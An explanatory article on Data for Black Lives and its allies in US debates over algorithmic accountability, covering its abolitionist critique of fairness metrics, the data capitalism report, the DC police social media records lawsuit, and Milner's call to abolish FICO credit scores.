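# Data for Black Lives in the debates over AI accountability, and its allied organizations

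## What Data for Black Lives is and why it rejects fairness and ethics as the goal

Data for Black Lives is a US movement of activists, organizers and scientists that opposes the use of data and algorithms against Black people and tries to use the same tools for their benefit. Yeshimabeit Milner, an organizer and data scientist from Miami, launched it in November 2017 with a conference at the MIT Media Lab and still leads it. The group takes part in the debate over AI accountability, which concerns who must answer when software harms people and what they must do about it. Many proposals in that debate aim to make the software fairer, but Data for Black Lives asks who controls it and often whether anyone should use it at all.

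Milner's official biographies call her the founder, but Daily Kos' *Data for Black Lives How to Design Justice* (2017), an account by someone who attended the first conference, names Lucas Mason-Brown as her co-founder. In her early 2020 New York lecture *Abolish Big Data*, Milner also mentioned a co-founder called Lucas, then working toward a doctorate in mathematics.

Yeshi Milner traces Data for Black Lives to two campaigns in Miami. When she was in high school, students nearby protested peacefully after an administrator put a pupil in a headlock, and the school district sent in heavily armed police. Milner joined a local organization that surveyed more than 600 students about suspensions and arrests and turned the answers into a comic book. After university she surveyed 300 mothers and families about giving birth at Jackson Memorial, the city's public hospital, at a time when Black babies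 in Miami were three times as likely as white babies to die before their first birthday. Managers who had ignored the families changed hospital policy once they saw the figures. In Hopkinson's *Interview with Yeshi Milner (Data for Black Lives)* (2024), Milner said that by 2017 she saw government agencies adopting tools such as facial recognition, while the scientists who built them worked apart from the people they affected. She wanted to bring the two groups together.

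About 400 people came to the first conference. The second was held at MIT in January 2019. Milner announced another for December 2020, but the third was not held until November 2024, at the Pérez Art Museum in Miami. Between conferences the group runs campaigns, publishes research and data, and supports local chapters that it calls hubs. In April 2020 it began compiling state figures on COVID-19 cases and deaths by race. In February 2022 it joined the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, in suing the Washington, DC police for records of how officers monitor social media. The police handed over documents that reporters wrote about in spring 2024. The hubs were harder to run because, Milner told Hopkinson, volunteers arrived with grief and addiction that no organizer was trained to handle. The group therefore set out to rebuild the program around a fellowship and announced the first fellows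 in August 2024.

Data for Black Lives has a thin public record since the Miami conference. As of July 2026, the dated index on its website listed more than thirty entries for 2024 and five since: three press items from January 2025, including Data & Society's essay on the conference, *Imagining Alternatives*; a talk by Milner at Brown University on October 23, 2025; and a press item from January 1, 2026, about a viral video scandal and Black online creators. Neglect of the website may explain much of the gap, since its banner still advertised the November 2024 conference. *Yeshimabeit Milner*, a profile by Brown's Data Science Institute, describes her as the group's chief executive eight years after its founding and as a member of the institute's advisory committee. The group evidently still exists and Milner still speaks for it, but its index lists no new campaign, report or conference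 after November 2024.

### The vocabulary

An automated decision system is software that makes or shapes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or police attention. Milner coined the term "data weapon" for those she objects to. In *Introducing #NoMoreDataWeapons*, Watkins (2021) first applied the term to any technological tool that serves to surveil, police and criminalize Black and Brown communities. He then extended it to credit scores, medical risk calculators that take race into account, and advertising algorithms that show Black users homes to rent and white users homes to buy. In this wider sense, a data weapon is a data system that institutions use to police, exclude or exploit people while presenting it as neutral.

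Milner borrows the idea behind "Abolition of Big Data" from the prison abolition movement, whose members ask how communities could deal with social problems without prisons. Applied to data, abolition means dismantling the structures that concentrate control of data in a few hands and giving data to the people who need it. Milner has had to explain that it isn't a plan to delete databases, though she does think some data should not exist. She also described urging the Manhattan district attorney's office to keep some records off an open data portal, because private companies could make money from the records of people who had already been punished.

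The AI ethics and AI safety research and advocacy communities often disagree about which concerns about AI come first. AI ethics focuses mainly on discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power in systems already in use, while AI safety focuses mainly on loss of control over very capable AI, or its catastrophic misuse. In *AI May Threaten Humanity One Day*, published in September 2026, Mollenkamp and Amistoso wrote that while technology and government leaders debated a future threat to humanity, the infrastructure behind AI already posed an environmental threat to many Black and Brown communities. Data for Black Lives is on the AI ethics side, and Milner spoke against the idea of AI as an existential threat at the Oxford Union in 2023. The organization rejects "ethics" as a goal in a narrower sense, meaning the codes and principles that companies adopt for themselves.

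### From a code of ethics to abolition

The group did not begin as an opponent of such codes. On April 3, 2018, weeks after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million Facebook users, Data for Black Lives published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive. It made three demands:

- that Facebook commit anonymized data to a public data trust;
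- that it work with technologists, advocates and ethicists to establish a "Data Code of Ethics";
- that it hire Black data scientists and research scientists.

A data trust is a legal arrangement in which a board of trustees controls data and owes a duty to its beneficiaries, here the members of the movement and Black communities more broadly. Milner later said she had known that Facebook would not hand over the data, at least not immediately, but wanted people to get used to the idea that they could ask. The code of ethics had a more practical purpose. University researchers who study human subjects answer to an institutional review board, a committee that checks consent and risk. Milner complained that Facebook's researchers published work in academic style with no such check.

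Nine months later, the emphasis had shifted. At the second conference, Milner handed out a pamphlet, *Abolish Big Data* (2019), which she later gave as a lecture in Irvine, California, on March 8 and at the United Nations in Geneva on March 27. Ethics still had some place in the program. The conference organizers built a cube, and participants wrote their demands on the outside and their own commitments on the inside.

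When Milner brought the lecture to New York in early 2020, her host, Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, asked what she now thought codes of ethics could do. Milner called a code "a cog in the wheel" of a larger strategy for holding companies accountable, and said that without a movement to enforce it, it was just a piece of paper. She still saw a use for codes, but a smaller one than when she had asked Facebook to adopt one. Few companies had a code then. By 2020 many were publishing ethics statements, and she had begun to ask who was funding the conversation about ethics.

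That July, Jamelle Watson-Daniels, whom Data for Black Lives listed as its director of research, took the case to machine-learning researchers in *Beyond Fairness and Ethics* (Watson-Daniels, 2020), a workshop talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). She argued that technology companies and technical experts keep power partly by claiming scientific objectivity and partly through intellectual property law. Researchers make this easier, she said, when they treat datasets as if they had simply appeared. To get beyond fairness metrics and generic talk of ethics, she proposed data trusts and "intentional data narratives", which are apparently accounts of how and why someone assembled a dataset.

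The data trust, by then the group's main constructive proposal for replacing company control, has not progressed beyond a plan. When Hopkinson asked Milner in 2024 what had failed, she said that an international working group on the idea never managed to convene, partly because of the pandemic, and that interest elsewhere faded. She allowed that a trust might have been the wrong structure, but she was not giving up on the need for one.

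The group moved from demand to refusal with the campaign No More Data Weapons, launched on February 25, 2021. Watkins called for an end to investing in data weapons, building them and passing them off as legitimate and neutral. His working list has sixteen entries, including predictive policing software, facial recognition, license plate readers, drones and gang databases, and the group set out to collect data on their use with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization. He never asks for a more accurate gang database. The list is loose, though, since it includes body-worn cameras, which many police reformers have wanted as a check on officers, and Urban Shield, which is a training program rather than a data system. Milner can also sound milder than the campaign's slogan. In an interview for Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022), she described the aim as pushing police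 departments to "scale back" on harmful technologies.

The following month she addressed the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main academic conference on algorithmic fairness. According to the summary in Data for Black Lives' *No More Data Weapons*, she told researchers to go beyond fairness, accountability and transparency and demand justice, power and self-determination. Some in the field already agreed. *Black Feminist Musings on Algorithmic Oppression* (Hampton, 2021), a paper for the same conference, criticized the fairness community's way of arguing and called for abolishing oppressive systems along with the algorithms that serve them.

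### Why a fair model may not be enough

The reasoning starts with fairness metrics, which compare how a model treats different groups. A common one requires equal error rates, so that, for instance, the model wrongly flags the same share of innocent Black people as of innocent white people. Anyone who applies such a metric takes the model's task as given. The result doesn't show who commissioned the system, what happens to the people it flags, or whether the task was worth doing. A model can therefore meet the metric and still serve a harmful purpose.

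One example is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. A hypothetical city has 100,000 Black and 100,000 white residents, who break the law at the same rate. Police patrol the Black neighborhoods more heavily, so each year they arrest 6 percent of Black residents and 2 percent of white residents. A vendor trains a tool to predict arrests, and an auditor finds that its error rates are equal. In both groups, it flags 60 percent of the people police later arrest and 5 percent of those they don't.

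| | Black residents | White residents |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested during the year | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged and later arrested | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Flagged and never arrested | 4,700 | 4,900 |
| Flagged in total | 8,300 | 6,100 |

The tool passes the fairness test, but police now watch 36 percent more Black residents than white ones, although both groups offend equally. The extra policing leads to extra arrests, which go into the next round of training data.

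A fairness researcher would rightly object that the auditor chose a poor metric and relied on a poor label, since an arrest is not proof of a crime. A rule that the tool must flag equal shares of each group would expose the disparity, but the vendor could satisfy that rule by flagging 2,200 more white residents. The tool would then pass the audit while the city increased surveillance. Removing race from the inputs would not solve the problem either. Milner points out that after decades of housing segregation a zip code can stand in for race, so a model can sort people by race without receiving it as a variable.

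She also borrows a test from the handbook of Critical Resistance, a prison abolition organization: a good step weakens an oppressive institution and does not help it last longer. By that test, an audit that a police tool passes can leave people worse off than no audit, because it gives the department a reason to keep the tool. The group therefore asks who controls a system and whether it should exist before asking how evenly its errors fall.

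### What audits have done, and what regulators can enforce

The group's own reliance on audits complicates this position. Milner draws on two by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. In one, reporters found that drivers in Black and Brown neighborhoods on Chicago's South Side paid more for car insurance than a sports car owner downtown, where there was more crime. The other examined COMPAS, software that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Its best-known finding was a gap in error rates between Black and white defendants, which is a fairness metric. In Milner's hospital campaign in Miami, organizers similarly measured a harm, published a report with specific recommendations, and got the policies changed without having to dismantle the hospital.

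Abolition also looks hard to administer. A regulator can write a limit on error rates into a rule, test products against it and fine companies that fail, but can do very little with an instruction to put data in the hands of those who need it most.

The group's best answer is a case from Minnesota, where officials in St. Paul and the surrounding area planned to pool data from the schools, the police, the foster care agency and other bodies to compute risk scores for young people. Black students there made up roughly 30 percent of the student population and 80 percent of suspensions. Milner's group ran a forum, taught parents and teachers what an algorithm is, and helped a local coalition plan its opposition. The mayor's office dropped the plan. The coalition didn't need error rates to win, because it stopped the plan before the scores came into use. Such a refusal is also easy to enforce,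 because an inspector only has to check whether the system is running. Milner told Hopkinson that the group had sponsored or supported more than twenty local and federal policies in the same spirit, but she did not list them. This account of the Minnesota case is also her own.

The case answers half of the objection. Abolition gives a public body a clear course of action when it is about to buy a system, or when it could drop one and lose little. It helps less where someone has to make the decision anyway. If FICO credit scores were abolished, as the group demands, lenders would still have to choose borrowers. Audits can supply evidence for removing a system as well as for repairing it, so the disagreement is over what should follow a bad result.

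The group also works with reformers and with industry. For its second conference, it spent a year on workshops with Google's responsible AI team. In the 2024 interview, Milner asked for systems whose decisions people can understand and contest, as reformers commonly do. She also complained to Hopkinson that industry funds many of the forums where advocates push back against technology companies. Five weeks later, on March 20, 2024, she represented the group at a roundtable on the effects of AI. According to Data for Black Lives, the Partnership on AI organized the roundtable for leaders in philanthropy and the social sector. Technology companies including Google and Facebook founded the Partnership in 2016.

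## The 2021 report on data capitalism and the work with allied organizations

Data for Black Lives does much of its policy work with partners. In May 2021, the US think tank Demos published *Data Capitalism and Algorithmic Racism*, by Milner and Demos's Amy Traub. The report fits the group's complaints about particular tools into a general account of who profits from data. Milner and Traub argue that racial inequality is built into the way companies make money from data, and that policy decisions, not technical progress, produced this arrangement, so other decisions could undo it.

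### Data capitalism and its roots in slavery

Milner and Traub define data capitalism as an economic model that extracts data, turns it into a commodity, and uses big data and algorithms to concentrate power in ways that sharply increase inequality by race, class, gender and disability. They chose the term over "surveillance capitalism" because they think the central problem is how companies use surveillance technology to reinforce existing differences in power, rather than the technology itself. They define algorithmic racism as occurring when big data practices reproduce and spread racial disparities and shift power away from Black and brown people. This can happen even if nobody intends it and race is not an input.

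The definition of data capitalism includes rising inequality, which is a drawback. Anyone who applies the label to an ad network or a credit score is already claiming that it makes inequality worse, and still needs evidence for that claim.

Companies record searches, purchases, locations and employees' activity, then sell the data or combine it into profiles. They feed the profiles into models that score and rank people, and employers, lenders and public agencies use the results to decide who gets a job, a loan or Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The people being scored can rarely see or challenge the calculation. Milner and Traub consider this imbalance more serious than the loss of privacy.

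The 2021 report traces data capitalism back to chattel slavery. Data for Black Lives' companion website, *What is Data Capitalism?*, gives the simplest version of the argument. Slave traders and plantation owners kept and shared records of the people they enslaved, including their purchase, sale, death, appreciation and depreciation. After emancipation, landowners tracked what sharecroppers produced and sold, then added expenses that they sometimes revealed only when it was time to settle up, which left many sharecroppers in permanent debt. From the 1930s, banks practiced redlining, marking Black neighborhoods in red on maps and refusing to lend there, so they could turn away Black borrowers based on an address alone.

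Redlining is the strongest link in this history, because it helped determine where people live and how much wealth they have, and companies now use both zip code and wealth in their models. The link between plantation ledgers and modern software is closer to a resemblance. Data for Black Lives calls the practices of slavery a blueprint for the way Amazon tracks its workers, but offers no evidence that anyone at Amazon drew on them. It also says that the slave-trading corporations of the 1600s and 1700s were worth more than Apple, Google and Facebook combined, but gives no source or method for comparing values across three centuries.

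### Work, shopping and the state

The main workplace example is Mentor, a smartphone app that Amazon requires its delivery drivers to run. The app scores drivers on criteria they don't know. Drivers say that it marks them down for things outside their control, such as an unanswered call from a relative, and that they can lose bonuses, good routes or shifts because of a low score. In May 2020 one of the drivers, Adrienne Williams, organized a protest outside Amazon's warehouses in Richmond, California. Milner and Traub also describe an employer that wanted to keep its staff longer and found that distance from work best predicted how long people stayed. Because of residential segregation, distance also correlated strongly with race.

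One of the website's two consumer examples is car insurance in Chicago, with figures from an investigation by ProPublica and Consumer Reports. Geico charged a Black resident of East Garfield Park, a mainly Black neighborhood, $190.69 a month. A resident of Lakeview, which is whiter, paid $54.67, although Lakeview had more vehicle crime. The other example is Facebook, which let advertisers exclude people by "ethnic affinity", a category it guessed from their pictures, likes and groups. The options included African American, Asian and Hispanic, but white users had no category because they were the default. Several organizations and individuals sued, and Facebook agreed in a March 2019 settlement to limit the filtering of ads by race, gender and age.

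In the public sphere, Milner and Traub point to automated decisions in criminal justice, education and public benefits, and to facial recognition software that disproportionately misidentifies people of color as wanted criminals. These examples overlap with the list of data weapons that Watkins published three months earlier.

### How a race-blind rule can produce a racial gap

Milner and Traub argue that race-blind algorithms can still produce racist results. This is their reply to companies, which often answer such complaints by pointing out that their algorithms don't use a customer's race. In an invented example, a car insurer's algorithm doesn't use race but adds $30 to the monthly premium in one zip code, where 70 percent of the insurer's Black customers and 20 percent of its white customers live. Everyone in that zip code pays the same $30. Across all the insurer's customers of each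 race, however, the surcharge averages $21 for Black customers (70 percent of $30) and $6 for white customers (20 percent of $30).

If the firm has 1,000 customers of each race, the surcharge falls on 900 people and raises $27,000 a month. If the firm spread that sum evenly, everyone would pay $13.50 and the gap would vanish. Black customers would pay $7.50 less on average, and white customers $7.50 more.

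The surcharge fits Milner and Traub's definition even if claims in that zip code really do cost $30 more per driver and an even price would make other customers subsidize those drivers, because it still reproduces a racial disparity. Their term therefore covers more than the usual charge of discrimination, that a company treats people differently without a good reason. The Chicago investigation supports the narrower charge too, because the reporters found gaps between Black and white neighborhoods that were too wide for risk to explain.

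### What the report asks for

The full report contains dozens of technical and policy ideas. On its website, Data for Black Lives presents a few broad demands alongside its cases and mostly does not say who should carry them out. The right-hand column below lists the most likely candidates.

| Demand | Who would have to act |
|---|---|
| Take the history of injustice into account instead of trying to be "race-blind" | Companies that build or buy algorithms |
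| Make pricing algorithms transparent | Insurers, or state lawmakers and regulators who could compel them |
| Oversee and regulate companies so that they cannot profit from racism, as in ad targeting | Congress and federal agencies, or the states |
| Give workers a seat at the table | Amazon and other employers, under pressure from their workers |
| Put the use and effects of algorithms under democratic control | No existing body; probably a new public institution or a data trust |

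Most of these are ordinary reforms that a legislator could draft. Only democratic control comes close to abolition, and it is also the vaguest.

A company that met the demand to stop being race-blind would have to gather more sensitive data about Black people, or let an outside auditor do so. The hypothetical insurer, for example, could discover the gap between $21 and $6 only if someone knew or estimated its customers' race. This is awkward because Milner is wary of data that others can use against Black people. A data trust, if the group ever sets one up, might hold such information more safely than an insurer would.

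### The evidence, and the case for algorithms

Milner and Traub argue mostly from cases. The cases establish that the harms occur, with solid support from the Chicago investigation and the Facebook settlement, but not how common the harms are. The insurance example, for instance, gives the bills of only two people, although the reporters behind it had much more data. The complaints about Mentor come from drivers, who can describe what the app does to them but not what Amazon intended, yet Data for Black Lives writes that "all of this is intentional." Milner and Traub also state, without giving a figure, that most designers of algorithms are affluent white men.

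The biggest gap is in the evidence that data capitalism dramatically increases inequality. Measuring that effect would require comparing algorithms' decisions with those that loan officers, managers and police officers made before, or would make instead. The report's opening chapters and the website contain no such comparison.

A defender of algorithms could use this gap to argue that people discriminate too, and that a machine's discrimination is easier to detect. An investigator with access to the invented insurer's pricing system could enter the same driver twice, change only the zip code, and see the price rise by $30. Nobody can rerun a human underwriter's decision this way. The underwriter may not know why one quote was higher, and may sincerely give an unrelated reason. If the firm replaced its software with forty underwriters, the disparity might persist and become much harder to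 prove.

But this advantage depends on access, which companies rarely give. In written comments to a New York City task force, the AI Now Institute (2019), then at New York University, complained that many vendors use broad proprietary claims to obstruct inspection and auditing, often with no evidence that legitimate oversight would hurt them competitively. Data for Black Lives has the same difficulty with car insurance. It says that it doesn't know whether zip codes alone cause the price gap or other variables contribute, and that this makes it hard to formulate demands.

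Access would not solve every problem either, since Mentor would pass a discrimination audit if it penalized Black and white drivers equally for calls they never answered. Even the industry-backed Partnership on AI accepts part of this point. *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences*, which it published, cites research showing that efforts to remove bias from data and algorithms address only some kinds of bias and may distract from worse harms.

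The defender is right about what an audit could do, and this is a reason not to simply return to human discretion. But it is a weak defense of an algorithm that its owner keeps secret. If anything, it supports forcing companies and agencies to give auditors access, which a coalition in New York was already demanding in 2019.

### Demos and the AI Now Institute

Among the four organizations considered here, Demos has the clearest tie to Data for Black Lives. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Capitalist in the Machine* names Milner and Traub as the report's joint authors, and the two organizations share the copyright. Traub recounts in *What Are Data Capitalism and Algorithmic Racism?* that they also held a joint event on May 19 with activists, scholars and public servants. The report suits Demos, a policy organization, because it treats data capitalism as something lawmakers can change. Milner told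 Hopkinson that Data for Black Lives stands out for its focus on building a movement, alongside research and policy advocacy.

The connection to AI Now comes from New York City's attempt to oversee its own algorithms. In August 2017, city council member James Vacca introduced a bill that would have made agencies publish the source code of systems they used to target services, impose penalties or police the city. By December the council had dropped that requirement and created a task force instead. The task force had eighteen months to recommend, among other things, how residents could get an explanation of an automated decision and how the city could tell whether a system disproportionately affected a protected group.

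*Confronting Black Boxes*, a report that Richardson (2019) edited for AI Now, documents how badly this went. The task force's website opened in November 2018 with little more than an "About" page and a contact form. The task force held two public forums the next spring and three community meetings over the summer, but did not post details of the community meetings on its website or make clear how residents could take part.

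The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) published only advisory findings in November. The mayor then created an algorithms officer post. Richardson, quoted in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), dismissed the new job as a way for the mayor and the city to look as if they had done something. Human Rights Watch (2019) pointed out that the city's oversight did not cover law enforcement's investigative tools. One such tool was Patternizr, which the New York police had built to spot possible crime patterns.

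Richardson's coalition published its account, a "shadow report", on December 4, 2019. A shadow report is a formal response by campaigners to a government report, but the coalition wrote this one before the official report appeared. According to Human Rights Watch, the coalition proposed audits of every agency's systems and much stronger oversight powers than the city had adopted.

Data for Black Lives was one of 22 organizations that endorsed the shadow report, but as far as the credits show, it did not help write it. None of the 27 contributors is listed under its name. Akina Younge, Deepra Yusuf and Jonathan Truong also endorsed the report as individuals, under the name of a project called automating.nyc. Younge, Yusuf and a Jon Truong, apparently the same man, later helped create the website on data capitalism, and Data for Black Lives' *Past Staff* page lists Younge.

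AI Now's approach in New York was to write rules for systems that agencies might keep using, including audits, public information and a way for people to question decisions. Data for Black Lives could support all of these measures and still want some of the systems abolished. Its endorsement shows that it agreed with the coalition, but not that it had a lasting partnership with AI Now.

### The Algorithmic Justice League and Data & Society

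The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016. It is best known for testing how facial recognition software performs across skin tones and genders, and for campaigning on the results. After an audit of Amazon's Rekognition software found disparities by gender and skin type, the league published a letter urging Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, to stop selling it to law enforcement. The league also lists testimony to Congress among its work.

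Data for Black Lives also campaigned against Amazon's sales of facial recognition to police, so the two groups wanted much the same thing on that issue. They differ more in their starting points. Buolamwini's group begins by measuring a system's errors, which Data for Black Lives treats as a secondary question.

Data for Black Lives has modest direct ties to Buolamwini and her organization. A conference program on the group's page for its 2021 report, *Data Capitalism and Algorithmic Racism*, lists Buolamwini for five minutes of poetry after a 45-minute keynote by the writer Meredith Broussard. The program gives no year but is apparently from the January 2019 conference. Buolamwini and her organization endorsed the New York shadow report in December 2019. In the 2021 report, Milner and Traub use her phrase "the coded gaze" for algorithmic bias that can exclude people and lead to discrimination.

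Tawana Petty, an organizer and poet from Detroit, was national organizing director at Data for Black Lives and then moved to the Algorithmic Justice League. Stanford PACS's *Tawana Petty*, a profile from her fellowship there between 2019 and 2021, lists the Data for Black Lives post as her current job. Sources differ on her title at the League. On her own website, she calls herself the League's former director of policy and advocacy, but Data for Black Lives' *Tawana Petty* page lists her as the League's director of community. She may have held both posts. None of these pages gives exact dates for her work at either organization.

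Petty's later views are closer to reform than to abolition, although by then she was speaking for neither group. In a March 2024 interview, published as Petty and Bussey's *Creating a Culture of Consent for Our Digital Future* (2024), she said she had never expected to promote regulation and enforcement, but had seen the harm their absence caused. She praised the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, for acting against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition. She also wanted to end exemptions for law enforcement. When her interviewer suggested that she lead a task force, she replied that there were already many, and that officials should act on existing recommendations.

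Little is on record about ties with Data & Society beyond Milner's early 2020 lecture and the essay on the Miami conference. The institute does not appear among the organizations that endorsed the shadow report. Research institutes routinely host speakers and write about conferences, and neither activity amounts to a joint campaign. Data & Society studies technology and brings people together to discuss it, but does not organize campaigns against it, as Data for Black Lives does.

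### The Washington police records

Data for Black Lives worked more closely with the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, than with AI Now or Data & Society. According to the Brennan Center, the two organizations asked the Washington, DC police on December 15, 2020 for records of how officers use social media to gather information on people and protests. The police produced only a handful of documents. After an administrative appeal in December 2021 failed to resolve the dispute, the two organizations sued the District of Columbia. The law firm Ballard Spahr represented them for free. Data for Black Lives (2022) announced the suit on February 28, but the Brennan Center dates it to March 1.

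In its announcement, Data for Black Lives called the monitoring "the weaponization of data" and objected especially to police officers who pose as friends online. A fake account run by an officer is not an automated decision system, so the group was using its terms loosely. But the records, which came to more than 160,000 documents and almost 750,000 pages, turned out to concern software as well.

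StateScoop's *Over decade of Washington, D.C., protests, police scanned social media for ‘disrupters’* reports that the police tried Dataminr, which sends alerts based on social media posts, with 40 free licenses in January and February 2017. They searched for terms such as "riots" and collected posts about Donald Trump's inauguration and the Women's March. Afterward they bought seven annual licenses for almost $48,000 with a Homeland Security grant. In 2020 the city paid about $200,000 for 50 more, of which 45 went to its emergency management agency. Another vendor, Voyager, advertised that it could identify activists or "disrupters" and map their personal connections, partly through fake accounts. Ivey Dyson, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, doubted that online connections reveal much about people's real relationships.

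Milner helped write two Brennan Center analyses of the records. The first covered the monitoring tools and what their makers promised the police, and Privacy International's *Washington, DC police surveil social media profiles* dates it to April 30, 2024. The second followed on May 15. According to Privacy International's *DC police saw racial justice protesters as threats*, it showed that the Washington police, working with federal agencies, had treated racial justice protesters as threats in 2020 and 2021, although the protests were overwhelmingly peaceful.

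The District also agreed to pay $400,000 in legal fees, according to MLRC's *Court Orders D.C. Police to Produce Thousands of Records* (2024). Even with a public records law, the plaintiffs needed more than three years and a lawsuit to find out how a public agency used these tools, and someone who wants to inspect a car insurer's pricing algorithm has no such law to rely on.

The settlement of the records dispute did not require the police to give up the software. The Brennan Center publishes recommendations for police use of social media and asks departments to be open about what they do. Data for Black Lives supported that push for transparency, but ended its announcement of the suit with a call to rid Black communities of data weapons altogether.

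## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the call to abolish FICO credit scores

Data for Black Lives had to sue the District of Columbia for records, but the Biden administration invited the group to share its views. In October 2022 the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, its non-binding guidance on automated systems. Data for Black Lives took part in one of the consultations that informed it but does not appear to have commented on the published document. Ten months later, Milner spoke at the White House and called for a more drastic measure, abolishing FICO, the dominant US credit score.

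### Five principles without legal force

The idea goes back to the White House's *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (2021), an opinion article for Wired. It recalled that Americans had adopted a Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just created, and argued that they now needed one to guard against powerful technologies. A year later, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) set out five principles:

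- Safe and effective systems: developers should consult communities, test a system before using it, keep monitoring it, and be prepared to withdraw it.
- Protection from algorithmic discrimination: they should test for disparities, guard against stand-ins for race and other protected traits, and publish the results when possible.
- Data privacy: they should collect only the data they need, ask permission, and avoid continuous surveillance at work, in school or in housing where it is likely to limit people's rights.
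- Notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them.
- Human alternatives: people should be able to opt out where appropriate and reach a person who can correct mistakes.

The Blueprint's principles cover any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services, and it lists credit as an example. A lender that followed them would test its model for racial disparities, explain its refusals and let rejected applicants appeal to a person.

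The Blueprint did not require lenders to do any of this. Its legal disclaimer describes it as "non-binding" and not government policy, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. It also does not limit lawful police activity, and police may even withhold notice to protect their methods. Many of the data weapons on Watkins's list are police tools, so a city could follow the Blueprint and keep them.

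The principle on safe and effective systems comes closest to abolition, because under it some systems should not run. But it leaves that decision to the organizations that build and use them. The decision also depends on whether a system is safe and does its job, while Data for Black Lives objects to credit scores for reasons that would still apply if their predictions improved.

### Who took part in the consultation

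The science office gathered views for a year through panels, listening sessions, meetings, an email address and a formal request for information about biometric technologies. These technologies identify people, or infer things about them, from physical features or behavior, such as their face or the way they walk. The White House lists Data for Black Lives among the 130 respondents to the request, but not among the organizations at its meetings. No one from the group, including Milner, is listed as a speaker at the six panels.

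In *Synopsis of Responses to OSTP's Request for Information*, Olszewski, Van Pay and colleagues (2022) counted 47 submissions from industry, 38 from foundations and advocacy groups, and 26 from academia. They summarized the arguments by theme without attributing them to named respondents. Some respondents wanted outright bans, which would fit the campaign against data weapons, but the summary does not show whether Data for Black Lives was one of them. Responding to the request did not mean endorsing the Blueprint, and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police, also responded.

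The index on the Data for Black Lives website lists no statement about the Blueprint. It also lists nothing between September 13, 2022 and spring 2023, so the absence of a statement is not good evidence of either approval or disapproval.

Data for Black Lives' allied organizations took part to different degrees. Data & Society responded to the biometrics request and attended meetings with the science office. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League responded in her own name. J. Khadijah Abdurahman, a fellow at the AI Now Institute, spoke on the social welfare panel, where some speakers wanted agencies to use automated systems to give people benefits but never to take them away. Tawana Petty is not on the lists of contributors. These records do not show what any of the contributors thought of the finished Blueprint, but the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which later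 shared a platform with Milner, publicly praised it as a landmark.

### What Milner asked of the government

On August 15, 2023, the White House held a roundtable on data brokers, which collect and sell personal information. According to the White House, Milner was one of four opening speakers from civil society. Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), also spoke.

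In her speech, Milner (2023) demanded that the government abolish FICO and dismantle the structures that give the credit bureaus Experian, Equifax and TransUnion their power. The bureaus keep files on people's debts, and FICO, a separate private company, supplies the model that turns a file into a score. Milner had first made the demand at a congressional briefing in 2018. She had also testified about credit scoring at the United Nations in 2019 and raised the demand with the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2022.

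Milner told the officials that when her mother was raising six children in Miami and studying nursing, landlords repeatedly turned her down because of her credit score. Milner also said that in 2021 Black women under 34 had the highest median mortgage rate of any demographic group, and she blamed credit scores.

Some of her claims went further than her evidence. She said that FICO's algorithm knew she was Black and a woman, then acknowledged that the company denies using race or stand-ins such as zip codes. She argued that outsiders can't be sure because the formula is secret. Her complaint about secrecy is fair, but it doesn't show that the formula uses race. She also said that "you can't sue an algorithm." But people could sue a lender, and federal rules then recognized claims against lending policies that had discriminatory effects without a legitimate business reason, even if nobody intended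 to discriminate.

The government offered something much narrower. In *Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra at White House Roundtable*, Chopra proposed to bring more data brokers under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which gives people the right to see their information and dispute errors, and restricts how others can use it. The big credit bureaus were already subject to that law, so his plan would have left credit scores in place. Milner still praised the CFPB's stance. Until the government abolished FICO, she said, the group would support a public credit registry, a nationalized version of a credit bureau.

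Milner returned to Washington on September 28 for a briefing with Senator Cory Booker. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *A Briefing on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Rights* lists her alongside Buolamwini and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint. The group's index lists her subject as legislative and governance solutions. In a message published the day before as Data for Black Lives' *Congressional Briefing on AI & Civil Rights* (2023), Milner noted that Congress was trying to regulate a technology with no legal definition. She wanted officials to understand that a new technology is not necessarily innovative or beneficial. She described ending the weaponization of data under the name of AI as the greatest civil rights battle of the time, but did not name a bill for Congress to pass.

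### Why a score that omits race can differ by race

A credit score predicts how likely a borrower is to fall seriously behind on a payment, commonly by at least 90 days. Lenders report their customers' accounts to the credit bureaus, and a scoring company uses past files to work out which patterns tend to come before such a missed payment. Its model combines a person's repayment history, balances, share of available credit in use and age of accounts into a number, usually between 300 and 850. Lenders use the number to decide whom to accept and how much interest to charge.

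Race can influence all of these inputs without appearing in the file. Someone whose relatives can cover an unexpected bill, for instance, is less likely to miss a payment than someone with the same income but no such help.

Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, measured racial gaps in credit scores by linking the credit records of more than 25 million people to census and tax data. They used VantageScore 4.0, a competitor to FICO. In 2020 the average score was 719 for white people and 621 for Black people, and most Black people scored below the threshold for a conventional mortgage. Black people whose parents were at the 90th percentile of income had about the same average score as white people whose parents were at the 25th.

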